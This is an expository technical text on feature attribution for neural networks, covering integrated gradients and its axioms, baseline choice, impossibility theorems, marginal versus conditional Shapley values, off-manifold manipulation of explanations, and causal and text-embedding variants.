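By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Each term in the sum belongs to one feature, so integrating the terms separately gives each feature a score:

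IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A feature's score is the change in that feature times the average slope of f with respect to it along the line. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*, which the derivation above proves.

For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), with baseline 0 and input 1, the score is the integral of 5·exp(−5α) from α = 0 to α = 1, or 0.993. This equals the whole rise in the output, which neither the gradient at the baseline nor the gradient at the input gives. With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score, so any complete method would also return 0.993.

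Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step and find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. On the saturated function, this method gives a total of 0.874 with 20 steps and 0.944 with 50. Taking the gradient in the middle of each step works much better here, giving 0.991 with 20 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two differ. This check catches a poor approximation of the total, but it can miss errors in individual features' scores that cancel out.

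The same researchers explained their motivation in *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a 2017 post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog. An image network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the results gave only 0.000046, and the resulting map highlighted pixels below a bridge instead of the boat. The researchers then dimmed the image step by step to black and found that nearly all of the change in probability occurred in the darkest fifth of the range. Gradients from those dim images highlighted the boat and its spout of water.

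Much of this failure comes from differentiating a probability close to 1. Dividing 0.000046 by p(1 − p), about 0.000039 here, gives about 1.2 for the log-odds. But the log-odds are about 10 at the image and negative at a black image with a probability near zero, so the change to be explained is more than 10. Using the log-odds as the output would therefore have removed most of the shrinkage but left most of the change unexplained, so gradients at points further from the image were still needed.

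### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by listing properties that an attribution should have. They did this because they had found that experiments couldn't distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty network, or from the effects of feeding the network strange inputs.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero |
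| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function never depends scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that agree on every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for af₁ + bf₂ are a times those for f₁ plus b times those for f₂ |
| Completeness | The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal |

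The plain gradient breaks the first axiom. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, where the gradient is zero. As with the saturated curve, this is a fault only if the score is meant to explain the whole rise.

Any other path from the baseline to the input also gives complete scores, even if the features don't all change at a constant rate along it. Sundararajan and colleagues took a theorem about sharing the costs of a project to show that only such path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They argued that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. The blog post went further and called integrated gradients "essentially the unique method" with the listed properties, up to certain averages.

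Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four repaired versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a given class that satisfies certain axioms. One version uses linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. Its case for uniqueness is sound, but only for someone who accepts the added condition of symmetric monotonicity and the restriction to that class.

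Averages over several paths also satisfy the original axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over paths that switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the two methods give different results. Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller on the straight line between them. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature switches, and each feature is second in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

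If the input in this example is changed to (1, 1), the whole line lies on the kink where x₁ = x₂, and the function has no gradient there. Software returns one anyway, usually by treating the slope of ReLU at zero as 0. A network that computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) then gets scores of (1, 0), while one that computes it as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gets (0, 1). The two networks give the same output for every input, so the difference between their scores violates implementation invariance. The unequal scores within each network also violate symmetry. Replacing ReLU with softplus gives (½, ½) for both networks, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients for ReLU networks can be understood through such approximations. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce a path like this, but an artificial input with many equal values might.

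### Moving two features together

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to integrated gradients with the function f(a, b) = ab and the baseline (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), the line is a = 2 + α and b = 2 + 3α. The slope with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a, so

IG for a = 1 · ∫₀¹ (2 + 3α) dα = 3.5

IG for b = 3 · ∫₀¹ (2 + α) dα = 7.5

These scores add up to 11, which is 15 − 4. For the input (3, 100), b rises by 98 instead of 3, and the scores are 51 and 245, which add up to 296. (The published figures are up to 0.049 lower, as a sum over 1,000 steps would give.) Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this result misleading because the score for a rises from 3.5 to 51, even though its value and baseline are the same in both cases.

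The reason is that b moves too. If we change a from 2 to 3 while b stays at 2, the output rises by 2. If b has already reached 5, the same change raises the output by 5, and if b has reached 100, by 100. Writing out the total shows how integrated gradients deals with this:

| Input | a alone | b alone | Extra from changing both | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 |
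| (3, 100) | 2 | 196 | 98 | 2 + 49 = 51 | 196 + 49 = 245 |

For a product, the method splits the extra effect equally between the two features. Other functions can get other splits, as the minimum did.

The total is the effect of an ordinary intervention that sets every feature to its value in the input. The score for a is the sum of the effects of many tiny changes in a, each made when b has moved the same fraction of the way to its own final value. It is not the effect of setting a to 3 while b is held at one value chosen in advance. Measuring the effect of changing a alone takes one extra run of the network, with only a changed.

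Chattopadhyay and colleagues also write that the entire change in the output is due to b. This is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but neither pair of scores measures that change. With (3, 5) as the baseline and (3, 100) as the input, integrated gradients assigns 0 to a and 285 to b. Their remedy, the average causal effect, averages over b, which gives a the same score in both cases but sacrifices completeness.

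### The baseline is part of the question

The two-unit network f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) has an output of 1.5 at (1, 0.5). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2 and −0.5. With the baseline (0, 2), where the output is −1, the scores are 0.86 and 1.64. Changing only the baseline changes the sign of the score for x₂, because 0.5 is higher than 0 but lower than 2. Raising x₂ can never raise this network's output, so a positive score for x₂ means only that x₂ is lower in the input than in the baseline.

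Sundararajan and colleagues defend the need for a baseline by comparing attribution with blame. When people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The blog post describes the plain gradient as also using a baseline, but one that is "too close" to the input. On this view, a good baseline is far enough from the input to be outside the flat region and neutral enough that the network's score there is nearly zero.

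A baseline needs more than a near-zero score. A tiny, carefully chosen perturbation can give a picture of a microscope a score of zero for the class "elephant", and if that picture were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant would include traces of the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition and all-zero word vectors for text. They admit that the zero vectors aren't a valid text input.

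Black is a questionable way to represent absence. Since the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises a penguin by its dark back. Sarpong and Commey list the alternatives and their drawbacks. The average of the training images is a uniform grey on ImageNet, which doesn't look like a typical photograph. Another method draws many baselines from the training data and averages the scores, which then add up to the difference between this output and the average output. A loan applicant can easily understand a comparison with the average output, or one with applicants the bank accepted. These comparisons answer different questions, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use.

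Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, show how easily people can change the question by accident. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then built a second network for the same digits with pixel values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift:

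b₂ = b₁ − w·m

where w holds a unit's weights, b₁ and b₂ are its constants in the two networks, and m is the shift, −1 for every pixel. Every unit receives the same total as before, so the two networks give the same output for the same digit, and both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

The plain gradients of the two networks were identical, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced different maps, as did the gradient multiplied by the input. For example, with a single pixel x, the first network might compute 2x and the second 2x + 2. A white pixel is 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so both networks return 2. With a zero baseline, the white pixel scores 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, while a black pixel scores 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The scores differ because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so integrated gradients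 compares the digit with an all-black image in one case and an all-white image in the other.

When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, which is black in both encodings, the maps agreed. They then added a fixed checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the constants again. Both baselines failed, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

They conclude that methods of this kind are reliable only for some baselines and some shifts. The problem seems to lie in the rule for choosing a baseline rather than in integrated gradients itself. If the baseline undergoes the same shift as the data, including any pattern in that shift, then x − x′ and every gradient along the line stay the same, and so do the scores. This is still a practical danger, because many implementations use zero as the default baseline and programmers routinely rescale their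 inputs. Anyone using a zero baseline should convert it back to the original units and look at what it depicts.

### The impossibility theorem

Someone might use the scores to predict how the network would behave if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) ask how reliable such predictions can be, treating the problem as a hypothesis test. For example, one could test whether raising a feature near this input raises or lowers the output. This matters for *recourse*, which is advice to an applicant on what to change. One could also test whether the network responds to the feature at all, which matters when researchers look for spurious features, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray.

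A test looks only at the scores and chooses a hypothesis, possibly with some randomness. Its *sensitivity* (which has nothing to do with the axioms of that name) is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Its *specificity* is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and accepts the first hypothesis with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1. For any complete and linear method, the theorem is that no test can do better:

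specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It applies to integrated gradients and to SHAP, which averages Shapley values over starting inputs drawn from a baseline distribution. The SHAP scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over that distribution, so SHAP satisfies a slightly more general form of completeness.

The proof needs three conditions. The hypotheses must concern only the model's behaviour near the input. The baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the input with whatever behaviour the proof needs elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the last condition, since a ReLU network can represent any curve made of straight pieces.

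The idea is to build two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but get the same scores. With one feature, an input of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, take two functions made of straight pieces:

- A goes from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.4, then rises to 1.1 at x = 0.6.
- B goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.4, then falls to 0.9 at x = 0.6.

A and B both equal 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so by completeness both get a score of 1. But raising x slightly from 0.5 increases A and decreases B. If a test given a score of 1 predicts an increase with probability q, it is correct with probability q for A and 1 − q for B.

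This extends to many features by linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature's score is the value of its function at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. We can therefore change each function outside the neighbourhood to give its feature the desired score without affecting the other scores, so knowing the scores of all the features helps no more than knowing one.

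The theorem limits what anyone can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Two hand-built functions are enough to prove it, because it concerns what can happen. It doesn't establish that the scores of an ordinary trained network are useless. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but it doesn't prove that the axioms conflict, and integrated gradients satisfies both.

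### Small changes and wrong signs

The gradient distinguishes A from B because their slopes at 0.5 are 1 and −1. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes, whereas complete and linear methods may be no better than guessing. Shrinking the neighbourhood doesn't help these methods. If A and B differ in direction only between 0.4999 and 0.5001, both scores are still 1.

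This doesn't make the gradient reliable for a change of a fixed size, because two functions can have the same gradient at the input and still diverge a little further away.

Less contrived functions can also produce wrong signs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models of the form axⁿ − x, the sign of the attribution is wrong with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. For f(x) = x² − x with a baseline of 0, any complete method gives x a score of x² − x, which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. But the function rises once x passes ½, so if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sign is wrong half of the time. For 2x² − x, the score is negative up to x = ½ but the function starts to rise at ¼, so the sign is wrong a quarter of the time.

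In both cases the score correctly reflects the change from the baseline. In the first function, for example, the output is lower at x = 0.7 than at x = 0. The error is to infer from this that the output is falling at x = 0.7. An applicant whose income scored −0.2 might reasonably, but in that model wrongly, think that a higher income would hurt.

### When the scores do follow the slope

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, read the impossibility theorem as a result about assumptions that are too general. If a network can do anything at all away from the input, scores that depend on distant behaviour naturally reveal little about nearby behaviour. They prove something about more restricted models. For a twice-differentiable function, every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) gives

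scores = ∇f(x₀) · (x − x′), feature by feature, + remainder

where x₀ can be any point. The remainder is the method's attribution for the part of f that a straight-line approximation at x₀ leaves out. For inputs between 0 and 1, they bound its size by LdM/2, where d is the number of features and M the largest curvature of f. The number L limits how far the method's scores can move when the function changes slightly. In the product example, taking x₀ to be the input (3, 5) gives 5 and 9, and the remainder is −1.5 for each feature.

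The bound requires L to be finite, which seems to exclude integrated gradients. Let f = 0.001·sin(100,000(x₁ − x₂)), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The value of f always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. But x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the line from the baseline to the input, so the slopes there are 100 and −100, and so are the scores. The scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, so checking only the total would not reveal the problem. SHAP doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the function's values.

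A similar bound holds for integrated gradients. Along the line from x′ to x, a feature's average slope differs from its slope at x by at most M‖x − x′‖/2. If the slope at x is larger in magnitude than this bound, the score divided by xᵢ − x′ᵢ has the same sign as the slope. For (3, 5) in the product example, M is 1 and the bound is 1.58, while the difference for a is 1.5. A user can therefore infer local behaviour from the scores when the function is nearly linear between the baseline and the input, but in that case the plain gradient would work just as well. The more the function curves, the less a user can infer about the slope from the scores.

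Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness and sensitivity (b) and keeping linearity. They assign scores to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build up every other function from these. With two features between 0 and 1, one version of this method gives x₁ a score equal to the average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ fixed at its actual value. Dropping sensitivity (b) has the odd consequence that, for f = x₁, the second feature gets a score of ½ at every input although the function does not depend on it. Subtracting the average output would repair this and lead back to something like the average causal effect.

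### Eight data sets

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the results on trained networks matter more to someone explaining a real network. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image data sets. They trained ten networks on each and computed explanations for 20 test examples, then examined whether one could tell from the scores how the output responds when a feature changes by 10% of its range. For images, they tested a sample of ten pixels. They ran integrated gradients with two baselines so that the results wouldn't depend on one choice.

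On the tabular data, local methods, which rely on the network's behaviour around the input, could do better than the complete and linear ones. We would expect this from the theory if 10% of a feature's range is usually a small step for such networks. The results varied, and the gradient would do less well on a more sharply curved network, so this doesn't show that the gradient is better in general.

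On the images, every method performed close to chance. The theorem predicts this for the complete and linear methods, but the gradient's failure is more surprising, because changing one pixel by a tenth of its range barely alters a picture. One possible reason is that the gradients of deep image networks vary so sharply that they are inaccurate even for a change this small. Another is that a single pixel has almost no effect on the output, which leaves little for any method to detect. The second would be less worrying, because few people need to know the effect of one pixel. Under either explanation, the results count against presenting a saliency map as a pixel-by-pixel guide to the effects of such changes.

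### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs to find out. They prove that enough evaluations reach any desired sensitivity and specificity if the model is Lipschitz, meaning that its output can't change faster than some fixed rate and so can't change much between two nearby test points. For 10 features, they estimate that this takes about 20,000 evaluations, and the number grows exponentially as features are added.

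Running a small credit model twenty thousand times takes very little time, but for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the exponential growth in the number of runs makes the full guarantee infeasible. The Lipschitz condition is also a problem because the fixed rate for a deep network is hard to determine and may be so high that the guarantee requires far more runs.

Narrower questions take far fewer runs of the model. It takes many runs to learn how the model behaves over a whole neighbourhood in which all the features may vary. If an applicant wants to know what would happen with £5,000 more income and everything else the same, one extra run gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to infer it from an attribution. Direct queries are less useful when nobody knows yet which change to ask about, and an attribution can then suggest which features to try first.

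Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores, although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to inspect the architecture, where they found a fault. The network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond had to contribute identically. Plain gradients would probably have shown the same pattern, since features that the network treats identically also have equal gradients when their values are equal.

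### What baseline methods can claim

Defenders of integrated gradients and SHAP can reply that these methods are meant to explain the difference between an input and a baseline, not to predict the effect of a small change. For that purpose, a negative score for x² − x at 0.7 is correct. Sarpong and Commey take this position, arguing that attributions are meaningful only relative to stated assumptions, including the baseline and the path. They want papers to report those assumptions along with the scores.

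This argument defends the total well, but it is a weaker defence of how the method divides it. Anyone can check the total, f(x) − f(x′), by running the network twice. When features interact, however, each feature's share depends on the path, and completeness can't single out one division because the shares add up to the same total along every path. In the minimum example, scores of (1, 0) and (½, ½) are both complete. A bank that has to divide the gap between two applicants' scores among their features may reasonably adopt the straight line as a convention, much as accountants adopt a rule for dividing shared costs. It should then present the result as a division under that rule, name the baseline applicant, and run the model again before telling anyone what would happen if their income rose.

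## Deciding which changes to the input are meaningful

When features depend on one another, changing one while the others stay fixed can produce an *off-distribution input*, one unlike any the training data would contain. For example, an applicant might earn more but pay no more tax. Anyone who explains a network has to decide whether the explanation should reflect the network's response to such inputs.

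The networks f = x₁ and g = x₂ from earlier have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x₁ always equals x₂ in the data, the data lie on a line, and an input stays on that line only if both features change by the same amount. Raising both features by 0.1 raises both f and g by 0.1, so the two networks have the same derivative along the line. If we *project* each gradient onto the line, keeping only the part that points along it, both become (½, ½).

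Any method that runs a network only on realistic inputs must give f and g the same scores, because the two networks never differ on those inputs. A method that allows every change to the input reveals the difference, but it reports behaviour that never occurs in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers, the difference doesn't affect any output until one thermometer breaks.

### Hiding a feature off the data

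Researchers often assume that realistic inputs form a *data manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and very few look like photographs. The training data determine a network's slope along the surface but do little to determine it in the many other directions.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that those other slopes can be almost anything. For any classifier and any target gradient, there is another classifier that gives the same output everywhere on the manifold but whose gradient closely matches the target. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input space has D, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most d/D, after scaling both so that no entry exceeds ½. For 784-pixel images that vary in 20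 directions, the bound is about 0.026.

They illustrate this with a bank whose classifier has a logit of 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient of the logit, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. The bank now adds a third feature, tax, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds this term to the logit:

1000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. The gradient, however, becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and in a bar chart the bars for the two financial features are far larger than the bar for gender. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged on all inputs, but this term changes them for any input where the recorded tax doesn't match the income.

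Gender still has a score of 0.9, which someone who read the number and ignored the chart would notice. To hide the score too, the bank would need other features that reveal an applicant's gender.

For image networks, Anders and colleagues couldn't write down such a term, so they trained an altered copy g̃ of each network g to minimise

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖h(x) − t‖²

where h is the copy's explanation, t is the target map, and γ sets the balance between the two goals. The target was a picture of the number 42. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the altered maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation carried over to test images, and one altered network was enough to fool the gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients.

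Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already fine-tuned large ImageNet networks in a similar way. For some of the altered networks, the explanations highlighted the border of every image. They also tried to swap the explanations for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both, which worked well on VGG19 but hardly at all on DenseNet121. Accuracy fell by around two percentage points.

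### Whether the altered explanation is false

The gradient (0.9, 400.1, −1000) is correct. If a clerk enters a tax figure that is 0.01 too low, the altered classifier's logit rises by 10, as the gradient predicts. But the gradient does not show that the bank decides mainly on financial grounds. Among real applicants, a man's logit is 1.8 higher than a woman's at the same income, while one more unit of income adds only 0.1, because tax rises with income.

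The explanation is therefore faithful to the function but misleading about the decisions. Which of these matters depends on whether the claim is about the function or the decisions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves on a wide range of hypothetical cases, including some off the data manifold. An auditor who saw a slope of −1000 for tax would also have good reason to ask the bank what it was for.

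Heo and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuning had changed the network's reasoning as well as its maps. They disturbed parts of each image in the order given by the original map, in the order given by the altered map, and in random order. The original map identified the parts that affected the output almost equally well for the original and altered networks, while the altered map did worse than random for both. They conclude that the altered map is wrong. The experiment is good evidence that both networks depend on the same parts of the image when the changes to it are large, although removing pixels also creates unusual inputs. It doesn't show that the derivatives behind the altered map are incorrect.

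### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. In the loan example, this means projecting the gradient onto the plane where tax is 0.4 times income. The original and altered classifiers then get the same scores: about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax.

Nobody knows the corresponding directions for photographs, so researchers have to estimate them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. The images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and used the directions in which its reconstructions could vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expect the method to be difficult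 to apply to ImageNet and to need a lot of computation.

The projected maps of the original and altered networks looked similar. Training a network specifically to manipulate projected maps also had much less effect than training one to manipulate ordinary maps.

The estimate has to be accurate, though, because a small error in it causes a larger error in the result the steeper the function is off the data. If an auditor of the altered bank classifier thought the tax rate was 0.41 instead of 0.4, they would estimate the effect of a unit of income with its tax as 400.1 − 410 = −9.9, when the true effect is 0.1.

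Even a perfect projection removes real information. It would make the two thermometer networks look identical and discard the bank's suspicious slope of −1000. Projection is reasonable for describing decisions on ordinary applicants, but poor for finding out what happens when a record contains an error.

### Setting a feature or observing it

The same disagreement divides users of Shapley values. Calculating these requires an output for inputs in which only some features, S, are known, so the method averages over the rest. There are two ways to do this:

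marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

The marginal version draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values, while the conditional version draws them only from inputs that match those values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the marginal and conditional versions on f = x₁, with half of the data at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average is ½, so there is a difference of ½ to divide between the features. The marginal version gives all of it to x₁. In the conditional version, learning that x₂ = 1 also reveals that x₁ = 1. This raises the expected output by ½ if x₂ comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so each feature gets ¼ on average. x₂ receives half of the credit even though the function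 doesn't use it, as it does in the projected gradient.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version confuses an applicant's real features with the numbers that the algorithm receives. The real features may cause one another, but the numbers don't, so the expected output after an intervention is exactly the marginal average:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

No knowledge of causes outside the computer is needed. For a question about the algorithm, this argument is hard to fault.

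Their experiments add less support. They tested linear models and defined a feature's correct score as its weight times the distance of its value from the mean. The marginal version came closer to this score, but for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the conditional version estimates a different quantity.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, and their conditional scores were similar, yet the fine-tuned network's marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, was zero. A score of zero is the right answer to whether editing the "sex" entry alone changes the output, but it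 isn't evidence that the network treats men and women alike, because other features can carry the same information.

Frye and colleagues also made artificial data with 20 features that normally agree, apart from some noise. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the other fifteen. A model detected the outliers perfectly, but the marginal method failed to give those five features the five largest scores in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional method made far fewer errors. The marginal method combines features from different examples, which itself creates outliers. This is a strong objection to using it to explain what makes one record unusual among real ones.

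Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) state the choice in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* In one experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. This was to be expected, since the test changes features one at a time and leaves correlated ones alone.

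Chen and colleagues' other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave the omitted ones some credit. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer this ranking, although they found that a less sparse model could itself spread credit across correlated genes.

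In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) seek a compromise between marginal scores, which they argue depend on irrelevant behaviour off the data, and conditional scores, which they argue depend too heavily on the data's distribution. They keep the intervention but run the model only on the data manifold. Their scores resist manipulation off the data but do not distinguish f from g.

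Researchers still debate whether to use the marginal or the conditional version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that much recent work has adopted the marginal version for its causal interpretation, but develops confidence intervals for the conditional one. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every unknown feature independently, which makes impossible inputs even more common. Their rating is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Sarpong and Commey recommend that papers name the version they use, which seems like a minimum requirement.

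### Effects in the model and effects in the world

Neither version predicts what would happen if a person's income rose. A higher income brings higher tax, and perhaps more savings and a different address. The marginal version ignores these consequences, while the conditional version includes every correlation with income, whether or not it is causal. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses a model of salary in which age, education and seniority affect one another, and finds that both versions describe those effects unreliably.

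*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) defines the effects that a feature X can have on a network's prediction Ŷ when X also causes other features Z. Suppose X changes from x* to x. Let Z* be the values of Z when X = x*, and Zₓ the values when X = x.

| Effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total | E[Ŷ \| do(X = x)] − E[Ŷ \| do(X = x*)] |
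| Direct | E[Ŷ \| do(X = x, Z = Z*)] − E[Ŷ \| do(X = x*, Z = Z*)] |
| Indirect | E[Ŷ \| do(X = x*, Z = Zₓ)] − E[Ŷ \| do(X = x*, Z = Z*)] |

The direct effect of X is the change in the output when X moves and the other features keep their old values. The indirect effect is the change when X stays fixed and the other features move as they would if X had moved. In the bank's altered classifier, a one-unit increase in income has a direct effect of 400.1 on the logit and an indirect effect of −400 through tax, for a total of 0.1. In the original classifier, the direct effect is 0.1 and the indirect effect is zero, so the total is the same.

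Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only if X and Z don't interact. For the product ab, where b always equals a, raising a from 1 to 2 has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1, but a total effect of 3.

The inputs of an ordinary network don't affect one another, so the input gradient measures direct effects only. If we know how tax responds to income, the chain rule gives the total for a small change:

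∂f/∂income + ∂f/∂tax × d(tax)/d(income) = 400.1 − 1000 × 0.4 = 0.1

Causation has a direction, which correlation doesn't show. Raising someone's income raises their tax, but editing the tax figure doesn't raise their income. The total effect of tax in the altered classifier is still −1000 per unit, because setting tax by hand overrides its dependence on income and moves the input away from the data distribution.

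Reddy and colleagues add connections between a network's inputs according to a known causal graph, and train them with the rest of the network. They separate direct from indirect effects partly for reasons of fairness. In their example, socioeconomic status affects education and job, which affect income. Status should arguably have no direct effect on a network's prediction of income, but an indirect effect through education and job may be acceptable.

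The method assumes that no unobserved factor influences several of the variables. Shapley values that account for causal relationships between features have a similar limitation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that two such variants require the exact causal graph, which may be unknown. All of these methods estimate effects on a prediction, so learning how a raise would change the bank's score doesn't establish whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay.

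### Gradients between words

The problem is extreme for text, because no small change to a word produces another word. A language model first converts each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an *embedding*. The model is differentiable with respect to the embedding, but almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a word. Using the gradient to predict the effect of replacing a word therefore means extrapolating over a long distance, as attribution patching does.

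Suppose an embedding is a single number e, with "bad" at −1, "okay" at 0 and "good" at 1. The functions e and e − sin(2πe) give the same output as each other for each of these words. But the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the second has a slope of 1 − 2π, about −5.3, at each word. Someone using the second gradient would predict that replacing "okay" with "good" lowers the score by 5.3, when the replacement raises it by 1. Real text consists of isolated points in the embedding space, so it doesn't itself define a direction onto which we could project the gradient.

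This example is contrived, and a trained model may well be smoother, but it shows that correct outputs on every possible text wouldn't determine the gradient. Potyka and colleagues blame discrete data for the poor reputation of gradients in both language and vision. This is convincing for words but less so for pixels, because their 256 levels are close together and the network's own layers can make their gradients grainy.

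Integrated gradients face the same difficulty along the whole path from the baseline to the word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. Each coordinate must still change monotonically from its baseline value to its final one, so the method adjusts the embeddings of the words it finds to meet this constraint. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from equally spaced points and finds the word nearest to each. Both paths stay closer to the text the model was trained on, but their points still don't exactly match real words.

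The standard method also moves every word of a sentence towards the baseline at once, so halfway along, none of the sentence's vectors match a word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the rest intact. It uses the "mask" token as the baseline where possible, because some language models are trained to handle sentences in which that token replaces words.

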